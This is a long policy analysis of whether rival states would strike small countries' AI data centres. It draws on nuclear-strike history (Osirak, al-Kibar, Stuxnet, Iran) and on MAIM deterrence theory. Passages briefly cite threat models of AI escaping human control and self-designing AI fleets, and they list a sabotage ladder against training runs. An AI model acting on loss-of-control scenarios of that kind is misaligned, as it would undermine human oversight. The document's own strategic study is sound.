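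Let *h* be the chance that the programme becomes dangerous before the rival's next opportunity to strike, after which an attack is useless. Let *g* be the chance that the danger disappears in the same period, because the government cuts the budget or the model proves harmless. If neither happens, the rival can strike next month on the same terms. Waiting saves the rival the cost of an unnecessary strike with probability *g*, and loses it the benefit of a necessary one with probability *h*. It should strike now only if:

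*h*(*fL* − *c* − *r*) > *g*(*c* + *r*)

The first set of illustrative numbers has a cost of 8 and 500 to be averted. If the programme is years from anything dangerous, with *h* at 0.01 per cent a month and *g* at 2 per cent, the left side is about 0.05 and the right side 0.16. The rival therefore waits, even if it believes that the programme is quite likely to become dangerous eventually. If the programme gets close and *h* rises to 1 per cent, the left side is about 4.9 and the rival attacks. With *h* still at 1 per cent but expected retaliation of 400, the left side is 0.97 and the right side 8.1, so the rival waits.

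A small programme is usually far from the point at which *h* jumps, and small budgets make *g* fairly high (South Korea's contest, for example, has already eliminated teams). Both facts favour waiting, but less strongly if a strike will be harder later. If a government announces that it will move its chips into hardened sites in two years, the neighbour has a reason to attack before then.

A neighbour that wants to stop a particular model has to attack during training, before anyone, including the researchers, knows how good the model will be.

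### What studies of the AI race conclude

Most research on preventive attacks and AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. Drawing on three scenarios of how the pressure to act could lead to war, the paper concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly.

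RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It still finds a low probability of war, but its comparison between preserving and preventing a monopoly now concerns "preventive attacks" instead of "preventive war". This change matters for small states. An air raid on the United States or China could easily lead to a general war, which is one reason to expect few such raids. A small state might not go to war in response to a raid, so the low probability of war is less reassuring for it.

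According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, the revised version has four main variables: the kind of shift in power a state expects, how well different preventive strategies would work, what the state would lose by using them, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The pressure to act early is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. Clark infers that the danger falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because the states that are behind then feel they have time to catch up.

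For a small programme, the variables give mixed results. The expected shift in power is small, at least while the programme trails the frontier. An attack would work better than one against a leader, and the attacker would lose less. The fourth variable, whether a rival regards conflict as inevitable, does not depend on computing, so two programmes with the same number of chips can face very different risks. A North Korean government may regard conflict with South Korea as inevitable, while nobody near Canada regards conflict with Canada that way.

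A programme a year behind the leaders will not create a monopoly on AGI, so rivals have little reason to attack it to prevent one. But a country that had reached AGI first, and wanted nobody else to have it, would have a reason to stop every programme that might follow, probably starting with its closest competitor. If that country were the United States, it could stop most of the others by withholding chips. China has less control over the chip supply, so it would have fewer peaceful ways to keep such a lead.

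Some American analysts take the use of force seriously. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, urged the US government to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Critics widely called the idea of strikes reckless, according to *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident monitor. The debate was about China rather than a small national programme, and a recommendation to run an exercise is weak evidence that any government would attack.

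Beliefs about the advantage of being first seem to affect how drastically people would act. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response and wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures. An exercise cannot show what a government would do, but the result is consistent with the conditions that Burdette and Demelash identify.

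*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the two leaders, the United States and China, as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates, so both sabotage. Allowing pre-emptive strikes in the model makes the situation less stable. Shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control, can restore a reason to cooperate. A small state and a large rival would face different incentives, because the small state can do much less sabotage in return and the rival loses little by attacking first.

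### Middle powers in a race between superpowers

A geopolitical model published in 2025 describes how superpowers and middle powers would act if AI advanced quickly and states did not coordinate to prevent dangerous development. It assumes that access to AI outweighs every other factor. In the model, once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves fastest, so its lead grows until nobody can resist it. The model predicts that either a superpower wins the race, people lose control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader while it still can.

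In this model, middle powers have little chance of competing to build superintelligence and cannot force a superpower to stop. They can ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower later violated its sovereignty.

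The attacks in this account target the leader's programme, and a modest programme that trains its own models, such as Switzerland's, would give neither superpower much reason to attack. A middle power is in danger because of its ties to its patron. A superpower trying to destroy its rival's ability to train AI might also attack data centres that the rival's companies use in allied countries. The UAE is the most exposed of the countries examined here, because the campus near Abu Dhabi could hold a noticeable share of an American company's compute.

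These conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that AI determines almost everything else. CNAS disputes this, arguing that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a lower cost than the alternatives, and might sometimes fail. Fearon, writing in 2025 for a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that AGI would end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If he is right, a nuclear-armed neighbour has less to fear from a small state's AI than it would in the model, because the small state could not safely use AI to disarm it. The modellers say that outcomes are much harder to predict if AI stops improving before it can automate its own research. They warn that weaker AI could still produce disruptive weapons, which a neighbour might fear from a small programme too.

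### How misjudged progress could cause an attack

A rival acts on its estimate of *π*, which may be far from the truth. When the threshold for attack is 1.6 per cent, a small error can change the decision. If the real chance that the two-site country's programme causes the feared loss is 0.5 per cent, but the neighbour's analysts put it at 2 per cent, the neighbour attacks a programme it should have left alone. With expected retaliation of 400, the analysts would have to rate a harmless programme as more than 80 per cent likely to cause the loss before the neighbour attacked by mistake. Weak states are therefore much more exposed to their rivals' errors than well-defended ones.

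Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, explain how uncertainty can cause preventive attacks. They note that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. In their model, if a rival can see a state's investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, it may hope to shift the balance of power before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is investing.

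A short calculation, simpler than their model, shows how a rival can find nothing and still attack. Let *q* be the chance, in the neighbour's view, that the country has a secret military AI project, and *v* the chance that its spies would discover one. If they discover nothing, the remaining chance that the project exists is:

*π* = *q*(1 − *v*)/(1 − *qv*)

The formula gives the share of unsuccessful searches in which a project exists but the spies missed it. Suppose the neighbour initially puts the chance of a project at 10 per cent, and its spies would find a real one four times out of five. After an unsuccessful search, *π* is still about 2.2 per cent. If such a project would certainly cause the feared loss, that is above the threshold of 1.6 per cent, and the neighbour attacks. If the spies would find a real project nine times out of ten, *π* falls to about 1.1 per cent and the neighbour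 does not attack, even though the country's actual behaviour is the same in both cases.

A rival can photograph a data centre and estimate its power supply, but it cannot tell from outside whether the chips are training a chatbot or a system for planning air raids. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues that military and civilian uses of AI are closely integrated and often work identically, so telling them apart would require intrusive access to military and economic secrets. That makes AI a harder case than the visible investments in Debs and Monteiro's model.

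Governments can make the problem worse by exaggerating their AI capabilities. A rival that relied on the announced size of the Abu Dhabi campus would overestimate the size of the campus's first block by a factor of 25. Such announcements help to win budgets and investors, but hostile neighbours hear them too. Public test scores correct some of the exaggeration about civilian models, but not about military models that nobody outside the government can test.

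Underestimating a country can also lead to war. Fearon describes how Russian leaders in 1904 were nearly certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about a 50% chance if it attacked at once. The Russians refused to make concessions because they believed Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could not easily correct them, since they would not have believed unsupported claims about its army, and revealing its war plan would have spoiled the plan. A country whose AI had improved its defences would face the same difficulty. Showing the neighbour how the system works might discourage an attack, but it would also help the neighbour defeat the system.

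Experts disagree about whether uncertainty makes leaders bolder or more cautious. According to a paper summarised in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure to act especially strong, or it might discourage great risks while the danger is unclear. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay that criticises MAIM, leans towards caution, arguing that intelligence about a rival's AI progress is unlikely to justify a war and that no obvious threshold marks the time to attack.

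Some statistical evidence supports the cautious view. A Vanderbilt University dissertation, *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, measured states' uncertainty about future military power and found that large shifts in power lead to fewer wars when that uncertainty is greater. But the result concerns wars between states in general, and leaders who hesitate to start a war on doubtful intelligence may hesitate less over a single raid on a country that cannot respond.

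The RAND and Pennsylvania collection also contains a disagreement about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states misread each other's abilities, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself the danger, because competitors neglect safety and security. A small state has almost no influence over how fast the leaders go, but it has some control over how ambiguous its own programme looks, for instance by keeping military work separate and announcing only the compute it has.

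In an essay in the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, regardless of what it can really do. A small programme's ordinary government chatbot could alarm a neighbour whose leaders expect AI to transform warfare, while leaders who consider AI overrated might ignore a dangerous targeting system. The risk could also rise suddenly without any change in the programme. If a laboratory elsewhere showed that AI could find and destroy an enemy's missile launchers, the neighbour might reconsider what the programme's 87,000 chips were for.

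## What attacks on small nuclear programmes show

The closest historical evidence comes from nuclear weapons programmes, because the attackers who hit data centres in 2026 were not trying to stop an AI programme. Since the 1940s, governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to attack a rival's few exposed nuclear sites before it could build a bomb. They usually decided not to. Those that attacked seem to have gained modest delays, and some targets became more determined or secretive afterwards.

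### How often states attack, and whom

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Their statistical analysis found that states were more likely to do so when they had fought the target before, when the target had a highly autocratic government, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and concern about international condemnation had no visible effect. Other researchers later re-ran the code and got the same estimate for past violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the choice of cases.

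Attacks on small nuclear programmes are rare. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when a state targeted nuclear sites in a country without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway and Iraq's raids on an unfinished Iranian power station in the 1980s. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) found only two peacetime strikes by then, both by Israel.

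Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* uses a wider definition and identifies 70 operations between 1940 and 2023, including assassinations, sabotage and cyberattacks. Some targeted states that already had nuclear weapons. A few countries carried out most of the 70. Assassination is the most common method in the data set behind Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2024), ahead of airstrikes, so a government that protected its AI programme only against air raids would be ignoring the method that states have used most often against nuclear programmes.

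In Fuhrmann's survey, every strike on a country without the bomb hit a non-democracy, although four democracies, Australia, Britain, France and India, had considered or built nuclear weapons. Among the AI programmes of 2026, the three predictors fit the UAE best. It is an autocracy, its interests diverge from Iran's, and Iran has now attacked it. South Korea has fought a war with the North but is a democracy. Canada and Switzerland have no obvious enemy like Iran or North Korea. However, autocracy may not make an attack on an AI programme more likely. Foreign leaders feared that a dictator would use a nuclear bomb recklessly, and they may have no similar fear about a language model.

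Attacks can also happen when the predictors suggest they are unlikely. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought a strike on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a direct war with it. Both attacked Iran in 2025. By then Israel and Iran had spent decades fighting through proxies and covert operations, which evidently created enough hostility for an attack. The lack of a past war therefore gives a state little protection, even though a history of war is a useful warning sign.

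*Unfair fights* (Schub 2017) finds that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant state faces a rival that is weak in conventional forces but rising. An attacker loses less in a war with a weak state, and cautious leaders can be surer of the result, so a smaller shift in power is enough to make an attack worthwhile. In Schub's earlier version of the study, based on 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programmes, the chance of preventive conflict rises by about 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16 per cent, between a pair as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq and one as unequal as the United States and Iraq.

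A small AI programme is at greater risk of attack if its hostile neighbour is much stronger. A model a year behind the frontier may shift power very little, but a small shift can be enough for a dominant neighbour to attack. South Korea is at less risk because it spends far more on its armed forces than North Korea does. The estimate is uncertain because states do not start nuclear programmes at random, and the weakness that invites an attack may also be a reason for wanting a bomb.

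### Attacks that governments considered and dropped

Fuhrmann describes several cases in which governments moved towards attacking a rival's nuclear programme and then stopped. A study of strikes alone would omit these cases and make attack look like the normal response.

| Period | Possible attacker | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | United States | China | Washington decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964 |
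| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | Egypt had plans to destroy the Dimona reactor but did not use them |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | Moscow asked Washington for help and did not get it |
| 1982 to 1987 | India | Pakistan | Indira Gandhi approved a raid on the Kahuta enrichment plant, which India called off at the last minute |
| 1984 | Pakistan | India | Pakistani officials considered an attack during a crisis |
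| 1994 | United States | North Korea | A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis for a time |

The best-known example is the American debate in 1963 and 1964 over whether to attack China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy worried that a communist government would behave more aggressively once it had the bomb, and he seriously considered force. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. Officials eventually judged the military drawbacks too great.

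All six targets in the table already had nuclear weapons or later built them, and none has used one in war. The governments that held back did not prevent the bomb, but the catastrophe they feared has not happened. They lost some freedom of action, since invading Pakistan or North Korea is now far more dangerous. Fuhrmann cites a study of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, which found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at forcing concessions. Rivals may similarly overestimate what they would lose to a small state's AI.

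These cases seem to contradict the finding that retaliation and condemnation do not deter. The United States spared China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences. India feared condemnation, and in 2007 George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb Syria's reactor because he expected "severe blowback". One explanation is that the data include plans as well as attacks, so a government that planned a strike but dropped it for fear of the consequences still counts as having considered one. The prospect of retaliation may stop some attacks even if it does little to discourage planning. With so few attacks, the statistics could also miss a real effect.

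### Whether the strikes worked

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, when the Iraqi nuclear programme was at an early stage. France had supplied the reactor for research, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, was monitoring it. The raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Libya wanted to retaliate against Israel's Dimona reactor, but Iraq showed little interest in joining.

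The traditional view is that the raid kept Iraq from having a bomb by the Gulf War of 1991. Fuhrmann and Kreps add that it benefited Israel indirectly, because France afterwards refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), however, concludes from new Iraqi sources that the raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, while forcing Iraq to use a harder and slower technical method. The programme was very inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer explains that Iraq built Osirak to learn skills for a later reactor, not to produce plutonium for weapons there. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the strike delayed Iraq substantially, partly because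 the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium.

The disagreement depends on what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. If Saddam Hussein would have sought a bomb anyway, the raid may have gained Israel years by forcing him onto a slower route. If he would have kept only the option of building one, the raid helped to create the danger it was meant to prevent. Braut-Hegghammer's sources make the second account more convincing for the early 1980s, but they don't rule out a later decision to build a bomb. The Gulf War then interrupted the programme, so nobody knows how long Iraq would have taken to finish it.

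In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The reactor was close to completion but had not started operating. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to hide them from inspectors, and few foreign leaders condemned Israel. Syria is not known to have built another reactor, which makes this the clearest success for an attacker. But civil war broke out in 2011, and Syria would probably have struggled to complete a nuclear weapons programme even without the raid.

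The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, attacked a more advanced programme. Iran was already enriching uranium at Natanz, and the worm destroyed some of the centrifuges it used. This caused a delay, but Iran kept enriching. Horschig, who describes Israeli involvement as alleged, classes Stuxnet as an operation that encouraged Iran to go further. That effect is hard to isolate, since Iran was also facing sanctions and the murder of its scientists. Stuxnet is still a useful precedent for AI because it shows that a rival can damage specialised machines without an air strike.

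By June 2025 Iran was much closer to a bomb than Iraq or Syria had been when Israel attacked them. Israel struck from 13 to 24 June, and the United States hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving a warning, and a ceasefire followed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*.

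In an early report, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by perhaps a few months. Later estimates were somewhat higher. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, drawing on Reuters, reports that US intelligence agencies had thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months if it decided to. After the strikes, they raised this estimate to nine months to a year, a delay of three to nine months.

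The war that began in February 2026 did not change that estimate. Israel hit several important nuclear sites, but the United States concentrated on conventional forces, Iran's leaders and its arms industry. Iran is also thought to have kept about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs. By killing leading scientists, Israel may have set Iran back further than the estimate suggests. The former nuclear inspector David Albright says the killings have made it less certain that Iran could build a bomb that works as intended.

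Iran answered the 2025 strikes by shutting out inspectors. The IAEA had been inspecting almost daily but has not been able to return to the bombed plants, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency had planned to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

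Pressure inside Iran for a nuclear deterrent has also grown. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iran has agreed not to build nuclear weapons. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) notes that the idea had previously circulated mainly in parliament. Iran remains in the treaty and officially denies wanting a bomb. It is therefore too early to know whether the strikes delayed an Iranian bomb or made one more likely.

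Braut-Hegghammer suggests a pattern that fits these cases fairly well. A state that has only begun nuclear research may find rebuilding too expensive. A state partway to a full programme might rebuild or give up, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has more reason to want a deterrent. This pattern remains a hypothesis, because there are few cases and each government's wider security problems affected its choice.

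### Three differences between a reactor and a data centre

A reactor can produce electricity, medical isotopes or plutonium for a bomb. A data centre has far more uses, from running a bank's accounts to planning air raids, and can switch between them within hours. Before the war, inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but inspectors who counted the chips in a data centre would not learn what the chips were computing.

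Accurate inspections did not stop Israel from attacking the Osirak reactor, because Israel did not trust Iraq's intentions. Fuhrmann argues that long rivalries lead governments to assume the worst, so inspections reassure hostile states least. Inspecting an AI programme would probably reassure a hostile neighbour even less than nuclear inspections do, though it could still reassure countries that are only nervous. A data centre's many civilian uses make attacking it harder to justify, but they also give an enemy more reasons to attack it during a war.

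The second difference is that model weights, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied and so can survive a strike. US officials have considered sending soldiers into Iran's tunnels to remove its uranium stock. A similar raid on model weights would achieve nothing if the owner had a backup, which leaves compute and skilled staff as the targets.

On the other hand, a delay could harm the two-site country more than an equal delay would harm a country building a bomb, because its model would be further behind the frontier. Enriched uranium stays useful for decades, and a bomb finished nine months late is the same bomb.

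The third difference is that a nuclear programme has a recognised threshold. Once a state has a working bomb, attacking it becomes much more dangerous, so a rival has a reason to strike before then and the state has a reason to hurry. The protection is imperfect. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, and Iraq fired missiles towards Dimona in 1991. Nobody knows what level of AI, if any, would protect a small state in the same way.

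Without a known threshold, a rival has no obvious last chance to attack and can more easily wait. The target also has less reason to respond as Iraq did, because a better language model would not prevent a second attack on a data centre, whereas a secret bomb might have prevented another Israeli raid. The two-site country might rebuild for economic reasons or out of pride, or it might give up and use open-weight models, an option for which Iraq had no equivalent. So the evidence that strikes make a target try harder is a poor guide to what a small AI programme would do.

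### Which lessons carry over

Hostility still matters despite all three differences, because it depends more on the relationship between two states than on the technology. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb, partly because the two had never fought a major war. A programme's size and ambition are a poor guide to its danger unless one also knows who its enemies are.

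Concentrating a programme at one site matters at least as much for AI as it did for reactors. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, so Israel could cripple either programme in a single raid. Iran had spread its work over several sites, some underground, and losing three enrichment plants delayed it by less than a year. The two-site country has three-quarters of its compute in one place, so it looks more like Iraq. It would also struggle to hide 160 megawatts of replacement computing. But a military project using 1,000 chips would need only about 2 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary building. A strike could therefore destroy the public programme and push the part that the neighbour feared into hiding.

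Small AI programmes, like some nuclear ones, would also depend on suppliers to rebuild after an attack. France's refusal to help Iraq after 1981 probably delayed Iraq more than the loss of the building did. Iran was less vulnerable to such a refusal because it had the skills to rebuild by itself. Small AI programmes are more like Iraq's, since a supplier already reluctant to sell scarce chips could treat the risk of another attack as a reason to refuse.

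The nuclear record also suggests that being far behind does not keep a programme safe. The most successful strikes came well before a bomb was close, when the target was easiest to destroy. A rival has more reason to wait with AI, because a small programme may never become dangerous and an early strike destroys chips that would soon have been outdated. But Israel did not wait for certainty before striking in 1981 or 2007, and a neighbour with the same fears about an AI programme might not either.

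An attack can also leave the attacker knowing less than before. In the earlier example of a rival that finds nothing and still attacks, the neighbour put the chance of a secret military project at 2.2 per cent after an unsuccessful search. Suppose the attacked country then expels foreign staff and closes its sites, which cuts the neighbour's chance of finding a real project from four in five to one in five. After another unsuccessful search, the neighbour would put the chance of a secret project at about 8 per cent, five times the 1.6 per cent at which a strike became worthwhile. It would then have more reason to attack again, even if the country had never had a secret project.

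## Whether a small state can deter an attack or a theft

A state that fears an attack on its data centres can try to convince potential attackers that they would lose more than they gained. The two-site country could probably make its neighbour hesitate to launch an open air raid, mainly because it has a great-power ally. Its threats would be much weaker against theft and covert sabotage, since it might not learn for months who was responsible. If the ally cut off the supply of chips, the country would have almost nothing to threaten in return. MAIM, the best-known theory of deterrence between AI programmes, is little help here because it assumes that each side can sabotage the other.

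### How MAIM is supposed to work

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every rival and perhaps even disarm nuclear powers. Rivals would not trust that state to hold back, so they would sabotage its project before it succeeded. Governments that foresaw this would not dare to bid for dominance.

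The threatened attacks form an escalation ladder. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts cyberattacks on training runs and data centres at the bottom, followed by unattributed sabotage (such as paying criminals to cut cables), the assassination of researchers, missile strikes and finally nuclear weapons. An attacker that starts near the bottom shows that it is serious and gives its target chances to back down.

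According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), mutual deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that states should discuss what they would not tolerate, develop ways to verify compliance, and avoid hardening their data centres in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Their main example of what to deter is a fleet of AI systems that designs its successors without human help.

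Unlike a nuclear power that threatens to retaliate, a state under MAIM threatens to attack first to stop a project. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, though most such attacks would be preventive in the sense used here. MAIM does not aim to keep data centres safe, so a government that wants to protect its own needs a different threat that deters sabotage.

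MAIM may also not describe how the leading states would behave. Delaney puts the chance that it does at about 25 per cent. Delaney reaches this figure by multiplying a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. These are one analyst's judgements and do not cover smaller states.

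### When only one side can sabotage the other

Suppose two rivals can each delay the other's programme by nine months. If one attacks and the other responds, both lose nine months and the gap between them stays the same, so their shared vulnerability discourages either from attacking. If only the stronger rival can attack, the other's vulnerability gives it an opportunity to gain nine months for only the cost of the operation.

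The two-site country could not hit the several dozen targets needed to delay the United States or China by years, while either of them could destroy both its sites in one night. Either great power could therefore, in effect, veto what the country built. Under MAIM, a great power has no reason to attack a programme a year behind the frontier, because such a programme is not a bid for dominance. But the country would then be safe only because its programme posed no threat, and it would lose that protection if the programme succeeded.

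A neighbour with no large data centres has no AI programme for the country to sabotage in return. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise warn that states with weak AI programmes might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting rivals' work or stealing their models. To deter such a neighbour, the country has to threaten something else the neighbour values.

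### The objections to MAIM, applied to small states

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can watch each other's AI well enough for MAIM to work. Spies can count chips, but new algorithms may matter as much, as when DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come too fast to track, and the work is spread over many laboratories. A state could therefore miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a nationwide cloud service and Washington mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence.

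A country with two sites and one national laboratory is easier to watch than the United States, so rivals are less likely to miss a breakthrough there. Mistaken attacks are a greater danger, because a rival that expects little retaliation has less reason to check its intelligence first.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time to react and easy to trace, and the victim can be confident that its own weapons will survive. AI progress has no clear line that would trigger a response, because a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. They add that fear of retaliation might deter the sabotage. In 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would risk a nuclear war by sabotaging an American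 project. This is a good reason to doubt that nuclear powers would carry out MAIM's threats against each other, but it doesn't protect a small state without nuclear weapons.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), warns of the risk of escalation. Mazarr restates the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. If both relied on that threat anyway, each would watch the other for ambiguous signs of danger, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

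A threat against the two-site country is easy to believe because an attacker would have only two targets to hit. A raid on a small state is also less likely to start a world war than a raid on a large one, unless the small state's ally joins in, but the attacker may feel free to repeat it.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, have replied to much of this. They argue that the race to superintelligence causes these tensions with or without MAIM, and that clearer communication would reduce them. They expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to react. They also say MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage.

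That last reply may be right about the attacker, but the victim still cannot punish sabotage until it knows who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja make another reply that is more useful to small states, which is that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. They note that no rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly what would trigger a nuclear response. Rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A small state could similarly promise a serious response to an attack on its data centres without saying what that response would be.

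*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, lists the conditions for deterrence. First, there must be a line that a rival has to cross to do the unwanted thing, and that the defender can monitor and explain. The defender must also be able and willing to carry out its threat, the threatened harm must exceed the rival's gain, and the rival must care about both. MIRI finds that MAIM fails mainly on the first condition. A small state trying to deter an air raid can meet that condition, because everyone can see when a missile has hit a data centre, but it may be unable to do the attacker enough harm in return.

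### Retaliation with the state's own forces

The strike inequality can be used to calculate how much retaliation is enough to deter a strike. In the earlier example, the rival feared a loss of 1,000, a strike would avert half of it, and the direct loss from striking was 3. If the neighbour thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the two-site country would retaliate and inflict a loss of 40, its expected loss from retaliation is 24. It then gains by striking only if it thinks the chance of the loss of 1,000 is above 5.4 per cent. Without any retaliation, the threshold would be 0.6 per cent.

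Conventional forces are the natural means of retaliation. The country can respond with aircraft and missiles within hours or days, and can choose a target of similar importance, such as the airfield the raid came from. But if the neighbour has destroyed the main site, the country may hold back to avoid losing the 40 megawatts it still has at the other one. A neighbour that expects this will put the chance of retaliation below 60 per cent.

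Limited retaliation may also fail to prevent the next attack. Iran fired missiles at the American base in Qatar in June 2025, but the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again eight months later.

Cyber retaliation is cheaper but harder for a small state to carry out. *How can small states deter cyberattacks*, published in the Australian defence publication The Forge, explains that small states lack the scale, offensive capacity and spare systems of major powers. Because it has fewer spare systems, a small state usually suffers more from an exchange of cyberattacks. In 2007, attacks linked to Russia disrupted Estonia's government, banks and news media.

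Unequal access to AI may widen the gap. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) reported that American companies had given or offered their strongest models for cybersecurity to selected partners, including the European Union, while most governments had no access. Those arrangements were for defence, but a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in an enemy's. Open-weight models reduce the disadvantage after some months, both for the small state and for its neighbour.

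Cyber retaliation is also slow to prepare. A cyber unit may need months to get into an important network, so it has to start before the attack it wants to deter. It cannot show the neighbour what it has prepared, because the neighbour would then block its access. The threat therefore works only if the neighbour already believes that the country has capable hackers.

Some middle powers, such as France and Britain, have nuclear weapons, which would make invading or bombing them far more dangerous for the attacker. These weapons are poorly suited to protecting a data centre, because a government can't increase their use gradually as it can with sanctions or air raids. Even one nuclear explosion could start a war that destroys the country, so no thief would believe that France would take this risk over a copied Mistral model.

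Nuclear weapons could still help indirectly, because a nuclear-armed state can retaliate with conventional missiles and be more confident that the enemy will not respond with an invasion. The two-site country has no nuclear weapons, so its ally would have to provide this protection.

### An ally's promise, and what the Gulf attacks imply

Even a doubtful guarantee from an ally can deter more than the country's own forces. Suppose the neighbour sees only a one-in-five chance that the ally would respond, but expects the damage from a response to be 400. This adds 80 to the expected damage from retaliation, raising it from 24 to 104. The neighbour now gains by striking only if it puts the chance of the feared loss above 21 per cent, about four times the previous threshold.

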